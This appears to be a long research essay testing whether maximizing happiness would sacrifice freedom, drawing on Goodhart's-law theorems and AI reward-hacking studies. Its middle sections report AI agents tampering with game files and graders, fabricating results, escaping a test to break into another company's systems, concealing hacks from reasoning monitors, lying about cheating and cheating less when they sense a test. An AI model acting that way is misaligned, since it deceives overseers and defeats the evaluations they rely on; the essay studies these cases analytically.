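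We can apply the model to the test by making happiness the only attribute in the target and freedom one of the ignored ones. The model then predicts no freedom beyond the minimum, although the maximizer in the budget example always kept a little. The results differ because the model assumes, through *C*, that giving up some freedom always releases resources that can increase happiness. In the budget example, this stops being true once freedom is scarce.

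Only a weaker result therefore carries over. A happiness maximizer will give up any freedom it can exchange for more happiness and keep the rest. A defender of the reduction can accept this and still say that happy people need a great deal of freedom. The theorem gives them no reason to change their mind, because it assumes an exchange they think is impossible.

The second theorem is also of little use in the verdict step. It assumes that utility rises with every attribute, so if freedom is one of them, it assumes that freedom has value even when happiness stays the same, which is what the test is meant to find out. Freedom, unlike suffering, may also have a natural minimum. If having no freedom is only finitely bad, losing it can't lower utility without limit.

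Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot can hold every ignored attribute constant, and its target values the other attributes as the person does, every gain in the target is a gain for the person. They also show what happens when the person keeps changing the target. In the worst case this fails, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain, so the person's safest course is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, and the target contains the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources, small steps are certain to help. If the robot holds the ignored attributes constant and the person also updates the target at each step to pair the most valuable attribute with the least valuable one, the process converges to the best possible state.

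These results help someone who wants to keep freedom while using a happiness maximizer. But they don't defend the claim that the value of freedom reduces to that of happiness, because that claim gives no reason to protect freedom when doing so would lower happiness.

In a related model, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), an agent can care partly about what its target leaves out. The model builds on work in economics about employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. If *w* is the true importance of something and λ is how far rewards rather than the true goal drive the agent, then the agent gives an unmeasured thing weight (1 − λ)*w* and a measured one weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is the reward for it. The agent has a fixed budget of effort with diminishing returns.

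Suppose that happiness and freedom are equally important, that only happiness earns a reward, and that *w* and *r* are both 1. If the benefit of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is half and half. An agent with λ = 0.5 spends a fifth of its effort on freedom, and one with λ = 0.9 spends about 1 per cent. When λ is 1, freedom has no weight and the agent is a pure happiness maximizer.

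Wang and Huang add that unmeasured things may "free-ride" on effort spent on measured ones. If giving residents more choice is a good way to make them happy, effort spent on happiness also gives them some freedom. They say this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as the connection is imperfect. This is the most important favourable case for the test, because people who reduce freedom to happiness believe the connection is very close.

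### Heavy tails

So far we have assumed either a particular relationship between freedom and happiness or a normal distribution. The result can change completely with the distribution. Let

*B* = *A* + *D*,

where *D* is the difference between an option's happiness and its freedom. To represent optimization, we keep only the options with *B* above a threshold *m*, then raise *m* and watch the average of *A*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use this model for a measure, a goal and the discrepancy between them.

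The answer depends on how common extreme values are. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in the normal distribution, and a heavy tail if they stay fairly common. In a power law, the chance that *D* exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−(β−1)</sup>, where a smaller β means a heavier tail. With β = 3.5, doubling *x* makes the chance about 5.7 times smaller, however large *x* already is. If *D* has the heavier tail, it is probably the cause when *B* is enormous.

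Normal distributions are a favourable case. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if *A* varies more than *D*, then for large *m*

E[*A* | *B* > *m*] ≈ *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* and *b* are the variances of *A* and *D*, and *c* is their covariance. In our example of a million options, these are 1, 0.4 and −0.2, and the formula gives 0.8*m*, as we would expect. Freedom rises without limit even though its correlation with happiness fades to nothing. They call this outcome benign.

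In the weak outcome, freedom levels off as the threshold rises. Suppose that *A* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that *D* is independent of it and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. An option passes a threshold *m* above 1 if *D* is more than *m* − *A*, which has probability e<sup>−λ(*m*−*A*)</sup>. A completely free option is therefore e<sup>λ</sup> times as likely to pass as one with no freedom, whatever the value of *m*. Raising the threshold further doesn't change the average freedom of the options that pass. That average is about 0.90 if *D* averages 0.1 and about 0.58 if *D* averages 1, compared with 0.5 before any selection.

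If *D* follows a power law instead, freedom rises and then falls. With β = 3.5, a completely free option is 5.7 times as likely as a completely unfree one to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.03 times as likely to pass a threshold of 100. Nearly every option that passes the higher threshold does so because of *D*, so the average freedom returns to 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this outcome strong, because pushing happiness higher now reduces freedom. By their rough rule, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent may already do harm when the goal is bounded and the correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

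Suppose freedom and *D* both follow power laws. If freedom has the heavier tail, its correlation with happiness tends to 1 as the threshold rises, so happiness becomes a better guide to freedom. If *D* has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options eventually turns negative, though this may take extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the correlation is negative only among about the top one in four million options.

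Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar division when an AI system maximizes a flawed reward but is penalized for departing from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise arbitrarily high. If they are heavy-tailed, some behaviours earn an arbitrarily high reward while achieving no more true value than the original behaviour. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails.

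If *D* is independent of *A*, more freedom can never make an option less likely to pass the threshold, so the average freedom of the options that pass can't be lower than the average before selection. Heavy tails can mean that optimization adds little or no freedom, but average freedom falls only if *D* tends to be larger where freedom is smaller.

In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, freedom has an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and *D* has a heavy tail, but very large values of *D* are likely only when freedom is very small. For a high threshold *m*, average freedom is about (η/*m*)<sup>β−1</sup>, where η is the smallest possible value of *D*. If η is 1 and *m* is 10, freedom averages about 0.01 when β is 3 and 0.0001 when β is 5. A lighter tail (a larger β) lowers average freedom here because an extreme value of *D* then requires even less freedom.

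El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an even worse example, in which *A* has no minimum. At every level of *A*, *D* averages zero and has the same variance, so it looks like harmless noise. But its tail is slightly heavier where *A* is lower. As the threshold rises, the options that pass it have ever lower values of *A*, without limit.

| Distribution of freedom, *A* | Distribution of *D* | What happens as the threshold rises |
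|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, varying less than *A* | Freedom rises without limit (benign) |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Freedom rises to a plateau (weak) |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Freedom rises, then returns to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | Freedom and happiness become almost perfectly correlated |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail, independent | The correlation becomes negative |
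| Exponential | Heavy tail, larger when freedom is small | Freedom falls to its minimum (strong) |
| No minimum | Heavier tail when freedom is lower | Freedom falls without limit |

The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for any case where the correlation among the top options becomes negative, including the return to average in the third row. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when the goal falls to its minimum, and would call the third row weak.

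### From a proxy and a goal to two human values

We can write any two quantities as *B* = *A* + *D* once they are on a common scale, so the theorems still hold if their assumptions do, even though happiness is not a measurement of freedom and *D* is not an error in the ordinary sense. We partly choose the scale. In the normal example, the remainder is independent of freedom if we write *B* = 0.8*A* + *D*, but not if we write *B* = *A* + *D*. This choice changes the description but not which option the optimizer picks.

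A more serious difficulty is that the tails of freedom or happiness depend on the set of options being considered. Existing care home policies have a different distribution from everything a very capable optimizer could build. We can't measure the tails of the second set because nobody has a sample of it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar point about general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they can't know how heavy the tail is for the difference between that and their target. The paper concludes that the strong outcome is a plausible default, because the difference could grow in any of the many directions the target leaves open. It also acknowledges that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The argument gives developers good reason to be careful, but it is weaker evidence about what a happiness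 maximizer would do, because not knowing how heavy a tail is doesn't show that it is heavy.

There may not be any long tails. A person's control over their life has an upper limit, and a human brain may have a maximum level of happiness. Suppose *A* and *D* are independent and both lie between 0 and 1. An option with *B* above 1.9 must then have more than 0.9 of each, so the search leads to people who have almost complete freedom and almost every other source of happiness. Someone who reduces freedom to happiness would hope for this outcome.

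Whether the two quantities diverge under optimization depends on whether a person can have both at once. A resident who lies in bed all day with an electrode can't, but someone taking a drug that left people alert and active might.

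## Do trained AI systems drop the intended route when they find a better one?

Nobody has built a happiness maximizer, but developers have trained many AI systems to maximize a score. They usually assume that the way to score well is to do the task well. In the test's terms, the score is B and doing the task as intended is A. Sometimes a system finds a C, a way to score well that its designers did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking.

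Because training repeatedly adjusts a system toward whatever scores higher, it can settle on such a shortcut without the system ever considering alternatives. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, can also discover one halfway through a task.

### A score that rises and then falls

Companies that make chatbots often train them with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training relies too heavily on those predictions. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its scores, which they called gold scores, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on 90 per cent of the labels. They then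 optimized a chatbot's answers to score highly on one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

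The formulas they fitted use a distance *d*, which measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling, that divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4 and picking from 60,000 gives only about 3.2. If the gold score *R* starts at zero, then

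*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α measures how much the gold score gains from optimization, and β measures how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The first formula peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking from about 150 answers would give the highest gold score, and picking from about 24 million would be no better than taking the chatbot's first answer. The second formula falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

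Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then favour answers that are far too long. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimization was safe with them.

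Anyone who saw only the first part of the curve would conclude that raising the score improves the answers. Yudkowsky expects people to make the same mistake about happiness and freedom. The experiment's obvious weakness is that the gold score came from a model and not from people, so it measured a growing disagreement between two models, and people might have disagreed with both.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

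Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, directly compared weaker and stronger agents in four simulations, covering road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed versions of the true goals, trained agents on these, and scored the agents on the true ones. They made agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In some simulations they also tried longer training, finer control or better observations. They define an agent's optimization power as the range of strategies it can effectively search, which is close to what we have called its option set.

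In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a side road, and the agent controls some of the cars. The true goal includes short journeys, but the flawed reward is for high average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge the cars by slightly slowing the traffic already on the highway. Larger networks stopped their cars before the merge so that nobody on the highway had to brake. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the ones waiting to join it, but the average journey took longer because the stopped cars were stuck.

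The switch from merging to blocking was abrupt. In five of the nine cases, stronger agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly once the agent passed a certain strength. A researcher who had tested only small networks would have seen cars merging and had no reason to expect blocking.

In most cases the flawed score and the true score had a strong positive correlation, even in agents that had already begun to exploit the difference between them. The exploitation disappeared only when the correlation was very high.

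In four of the nine cases, making agents stronger did not lower the true score. In Riverraid, for example, the true goal was the game score, but one flawed goal rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points. A few agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

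The pandemic case is harder to judge. The flawed goal counted health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, before hospitals filled up, which kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would prefer that policy, and it counts as a failure only because the researchers included political cost in the true goal.

### Agents that find shortcuts while they work

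*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told AI agents to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 model won no games normally, but it hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

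These agents had no honest way to win, so it is not very surprising that they looked for another way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents tasks they could do honestly. The instructions told them to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. An o3 agent listed the folder's contents, noticed a file of answers intended for the grading program, and copied the answers out in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and worked out that it checked only for three numbers and a model file, so the agent invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

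Thaman tested 13 models from four companies, and they took such shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 per cent of cases. Each task also had a harder version, with more data, tighter limits or extra checks. The shortcuts stayed the same, but an honest solution now took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Shortcuts, standard version | Shortcuts, harder version |
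|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate went up for all 13 models. The increases for the models that started near zero are too small to mean much individually, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be chance. It also fits what we would expect from the budget example. Agents used the intended route less because it had become harder, even though the shortcut was no more effective than before.

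Whether agents hack depends heavily on the task. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) gave agents several tasks that they could tackle by training models and measuring the results. On questions from a mathematics competition, no agent hacked in any run. On a test of calling software functions, the automatic check flagged most runs as hacking. Hacking also varied by model. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly always looked up which test questions they had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. The GPT models hacked less, and when they did, they usually repeated the same training with different random numbers and kept the best result.

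AI agents can take shortcuts at very high rates when the shortcuts are easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven leading agents took them in 57.1 per cent of runs. Prompts that stressed the need for valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted work they had recognized as invalid, so they were not simply confused about the task.

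Agents may start on the intended route and take a shortcut only later. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 314 agent runs that contained reward hacking and found that agents did legitimate work before exploiting a weakness. Watching only the first few steps of these runs would not have revealed the hacking.

Some agents have gone far outside the setting their designers imagined. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The designers had presumably pictured a range of ways to solve the test's problems, some better than others. Breaking into another company was in Π<sub>M</sub>, the set of options the agents had, but not in Π<sub>N</sub>,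 the set the designers imagined.

When Thaman protected the grading files, checked each step and restricted what agents could read, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and agents solved about as many tasks as before. But *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested coding models on difficult tasks in an environment already hardened against hacking, and nearly every model still tried to hack.

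### When training acts on the written reasoning

Developers can also try to catch shortcuts by reading a model's reasoning. In Thaman's tests, 72 per cent of the shortcuts taken by models with readable reasoning came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) built a small detector and tested it on runs by coding agents that had been told to hack. These runs can't be used to estimate how often agents hack unprompted, but they are useful for learning which evidence reveals a hack. With the agents' reasoning included, the detector caught 83 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other runs. With only the commands and their output, it caught 9 per cent. A version trained specifically on commands and output caught 23 per cent.

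It therefore matters whether models keep writing down what they are doing. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote as it reasoned. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

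The 61 per cent fall is in vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If hacking itself increased by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number the model discussed would have fallen from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google treats this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less. If a model loses points when a shortcut shows up in its reasoning, it can score better by taking fewer shortcuts or just by mentioning fewer. Under direct pressure, the model seems to have learned to mention fewer, which fits Arbital's warning that blocking one unwanted strategy tends to produce a similar one.

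### Whether more capable systems hack more

If a larger option set contains more shortcuts, we might expect stronger systems to hack more. Pan and colleagues found this in five cases out of nine, and the chess results for o1-preview and o3 fit the same pattern. There is also some evidence that hacking, once learned, spreads to other tasks more in larger models. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models to take shortcuts on low-stakes tasks raised their rate of hacking from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks where it would do serious harm. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were artificial and resembled one another, so the models did not have to generalise far.

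Other comparisons show no such effect. Gao and colleagues optimized two chatbots, one five times the size of the other, against the same reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved slightly more tasks than o3 and took no shortcuts on the standard versions.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as any attempt to go outside the task or break its rules, such as searching the internet for a solution. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The Chinese article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent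 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, so the rate did not steadily rise or fall from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The institute thinks the rate depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

The newest measurements support that view, since some of the most capable models available are among those that hack least. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. InternetUA adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both hacked in 4.1 per cent, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent.

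Two DeepSeek models offer the best evidence that training affects how often a model takes shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and initial training on text, but V3 was then trained mainly to imitate good examples, while R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests they solved similar numbers of tasks, but R1-Zero took shortcuts more than twenty times as often. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole explanation.

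Greater capability can probably both increase and reduce hacking. A stronger agent can find more shortcuts, but it can also do more tasks honestly, and results from the harder versions of Thaman's tasks suggest that agents hack more when honest work is difficult. Training also affects how willing an agent is to use the shortcuts it finds.

A low cheating rate can be misleading, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In quick and tentative experiments, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across a set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In one of those tasks, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous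 version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

Even if the low rates are genuine, they don't weaken the search step, which concerns an optimizer that cares only about B. Developers who train a model not to cheat give it reasons to care about something besides the score. If the model then passes up a high-scoring shortcut, it is no longer purely maximizing the score, just as a care home manager who refuses to use electrodes is not purely maximizing happiness.

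### Telling apart two goals that usually agree

One experiment applies almost the same method as Yudkowsky's test to AI systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, worked with OpenAI to find out whether models do what their developers want or whatever earns a high score. As the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 explains in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), these two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grading program rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the goals conflict.

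Researchers trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents said that the company's leaders valued honesty, but that the grader rewarded finishing the task even by lying. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that they needed to edit to finish the task. With a late training version of o3, the copy that expected a reward for finishing broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that expected a reward for honesty.

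A model that followed the leaders' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. Nobody could have told the two goals apart by collecting more examples from ordinary training; they needed a case where the goals led to different actions. The test of happiness and freedom needs a C for the same reason.

### From scores to human values

Reward hacking is strong evidence that a search can find routes that the people who set the target never considered, but weaker evidence about how often such routes exist. Researchers who study hacking choose or build tasks with openings, so a rate of 57 per cent describes those tasks, not targets in general. Nobody found an opening in some targets, such as the mathematics questions. Someone who claims that freedom matters only as a means to happiness can reply that happiness is like those questions, and that people can't get a great deal of it without freedom.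 Experiments on coding agents can't refute this, because the answer depends on human brains.

Many hacks are also poor models of C. An agent that invents its results gets a high score without the success that the score was supposed to measure. Similarly, a care home manager who filled in the residents' happiness questionnaires for them would raise reported happiness, but the test needs a strategy that makes the residents happier. The blocked cars in the traffic simulation are a better model, because the average speed of the traffic really did increase.

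Most importantly, the experimenters knew in advance what they wanted. Nobody believes that passing a software test is valuable in itself, so when an agent passes by cheating, everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. There is no such agreement about happiness. If a search found a way to make people much happier without freedom, someone who thinks that only happiness matters would see it as a better way to get what everyone wanted all along, not as a hack.

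## How do proposals for a single simple AI goal fare under the test?

People who propose one simple goal for a powerful AI usually defend it by pointing to other good things it would bring. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expected his goal to produce art and science, and Elon Musk expected his to keep humanity alive. In the test's terms, the goal is B and the promised goods are A. These proposals are easier to judge than the reduction of freedom to happiness, because their supporters already want the goods they promise. If an AI could get more B with a strategy that leaves out A, the proposal fails by its supporters' own standards.

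Critics sometimes describe such a strategy in enough detail for others to check that it would work. At other times they only expect that a powerful search would find one, which is a weaker objection.

### Compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Newton's law of gravity, for example, replaces a long record of falling apples with a short formula. The agent's reward is

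*C*(old program) − *C*(new program),

where *C* is the number of bits the program needs to reproduce everything observed so far. Only improvement earns a reward. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn, and an agent watching white noise can never learn anything, so both get bored.

Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains much of science and art. Physicists design experiments that reveal new laws, and artists combine familiar things so that people notice a pattern the things share. Listeners want a new song to be strange enough to surprise them but familiar enough to learn. He suggests in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) that intelligent agents "function or should function" in this way.

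According to Arbital, Schmidhuber told the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that gain in compression was the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested a rival strategy. The AI could build a box that picks a random key, uses it to encrypt a long string of 1s, shows the AI the encrypted string, and then reveals the key.

Suppose the string has a million digits. Without the key, it looks like noise and takes about a million bits to store. Once the AI has the key, it only has to store the key and a short instruction to encrypt a million 1s. It earns a reward of nearly a million bits, and the box picks another key.

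This strategy is hard to beat, because an agent can't save more bits than it takes in, and the box lets it save nearly all of them. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, the AI would get almost 100,000 bits of reward from the box for each second of data. Ordinary experience is already partly predictable before anyone makes a discovery, so a new scientific law can save only some of the remaining bits.

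In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits Steve Rayhawk with a similar strategy and works out when it succeeds. A good pseudorandom number generator can turn a secret seed of *n* bits into a random-looking sequence of 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits. If *n* is 30, the sequence has about a billion bits, but an agent that learns the seed can store the sequence as those 30 bits and a short program.

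If the agent may use any program and counts only the program's length, the strategy fails. The agent can already store a short program that tries every seed until one produces the right opening digits, so learning the seed saves almost nothing. Schmidhuber also considers a version of *C* that adds the logarithm of the program's running time. There, learning the seed saves at most about log *n* bits, or 5 bits when *n* is 30.

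But trying every seed quickly becomes impractical as seeds get longer, and Schmidhuber's proposal is for agents with limited computing power. Looks concludes that the problem remains for these agents.

Schmidhuber's paper came out before the summit, but it contains two possible replies. The first is that noise is boring. His first design, from 1990, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, and follow-up work in 1991 pointed out that such an agent would keep returning to noise. Rewarding improvement in prediction solved that problem, but it doesn't rule out the box, because the AI knows that the encrypted string will become compressible. According to the paper, a good agent looks for exactly this kind of data.

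The better reply is that compression need not be the only goal. In the paper's formal model, an agent's total reward combines curiosity with external rewards, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall. Schmidhuber also doesn't try to explain the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day by compression. An agent with enough external reward at stake would leave the box and get on with its work. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity as one drive among several, but it gives up the proposal that the agent have a single goal.

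Looks suggests weighting some data more heavily, so that compressing books or faces earns a reward and compressing pseudorandom digits earns none. Someone would then have to decide which data matter, and the weights would bring back many of the values that the simple goal was supposed to replace.

### Complexity

Yudkowsky objected that an AI told to maximize complexity would look for something more complex than a mother's love for her child. He didn't say what that would be, so his objection rests on a general expectation that such a thing exists.

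Whether we can name a rival depends on what "complexity" means. If it means Kolmogorov complexity, random noise is an obvious rival. A million random digits can hardly be compressed, while a record of family life contains many repetitions that a program could use to shorten it. An AI maximizing Kolmogorov complexity would therefore do better to fill its memory with noise than to look after families.

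*Complexity based moral values*, a post defending a morality based on complexity, answers that neither noise nor a very regular signal is complex in the intuitive sense, but some patterns are. It admits that this idea may be hard to formalize. Its example is an encrypted copy of Shakespeare's works, which nobody could tell apart from random digits in practice but which deserves a higher score once we know what it is.

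With this answer, the goal no longer looks simple. If two strings that look alike can differ in complexity because Shakespeare wrote one of them, an AI can't measure complexity from the data alone. It also needs to know which origins matter. Until someone defines complexity, nobody can show that another strategy would score higher than a mother's love, or that a mother's love would score well.

Yudkowsky's other objection was about the direction of justification. Someone who valued only complexity would defend a mother's love by the complexity it adds, and would have to accept that the love would lose its value if it became simpler. *Fake Utility Functions* points out that this argument doesn't make complexity more appealing, which may be why people rarely use it.

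We can apply this check without imagining a superintelligent AI. Suppose a mother's love for her baby is simple and steady, but years later jealousy and old grievances have made the relationship far more complicated. Someone who valued only complexity would have to call this an improvement, so anyone who disagrees must value something besides complexity.

The check is weaker when we know only how a person argues. Scientists often support a new theory by showing that it gives the right answer in familiar cases, and a philosopher might defend a general principle of value the same way. Someone who argues that complexity leads to love could be honestly trying to show that the principle agrees with what people already believe. To find out whether they are, we need to ask about cases where complexity and love conflict.

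### Curiosity and truth

Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's safety plan that year for his new company, xAI, which was to build a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI. Musk thought it would be "pro-humanity" because humanity makes the universe more interesting, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

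Musk recommended curiosity "from an AI safety standpoint", as a way of protecting people. He did not claim that people matter only because they are interesting. His plan therefore depends on a prediction about what a curious AI would do, and testing that prediction requires only the search step.

The comparison between Earth and Mars covers only two options, and Alexander offers several more. The AI might scan everyone, dispose of their bodies, and simulate people in whatever situations it was studying. The simulations could be crude if they provided enough information. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might study human flourishing for a while and then move on, as scientists have done with colonies of happy rats.

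Other rivals depend on how the AI understands curiosity. If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could empty the solar system and be certain it had missed nothing. If it measured interest by a mathematical definition of complexity, it might replace people with random noise. Schmidhuber's reward for learning avoids the noise but leads to the encryption box.

The best reply available to Musk is that people are hard to predict and that a simulation might leave out whatever makes them unpredictable. An AI that destroyed the only civilization it knew of would also destroy evidence it could never replace. This gives a curious AI a good reason not to act hastily, but no reason to make anyone's life go well. Even the reason for caution no longer applies once the AI can learn more by using the same resources for something else.

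Alexander's alternatives to a thriving human society are specific enough to discuss, but nobody can prove that they would be more interesting, because Musk never defined "interesting". More broadly, Alexander predicts that something people find very boring would score highest under most formal definitions of curiosity. Noise and the encryption box are good examples, though they don't show that every definition has this problem. He thinks understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI as long as it isn't the whole plan.

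*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar prediction about truth-seeking. It argues that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths, but doesn't describe a better one. If the goal were to produce as many true statements as possible, a computer adding pairs of numbers would do far better than people. If only interesting truths counted, we would again need to know what makes something interesting.

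The supplement also describes what happened when xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". The incident is evidence that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they have in mind. It is little evidence of what an AI that cared only about truth would do, because Grok was not such an AI.

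### Empowerment

Yudkowsky thinks leaving a single value out of an AI's goal could be disastrous. His example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which people get everything they want except control over their own lives. An obvious remedy is to make people's control over their lives the AI's goal. This reverses the example of freedom and happiness, because the AI now maximizes freedom and people hope happiness will follow.

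Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of such control. An agent's empowerment is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is what the agent does, *S* is what it later observes, and *I* is the amount of information that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a fully predictable world, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A care home resident who can choose among eight ways to spend the day has 3 bits of empowerment, and one whose day the staff decide has none.

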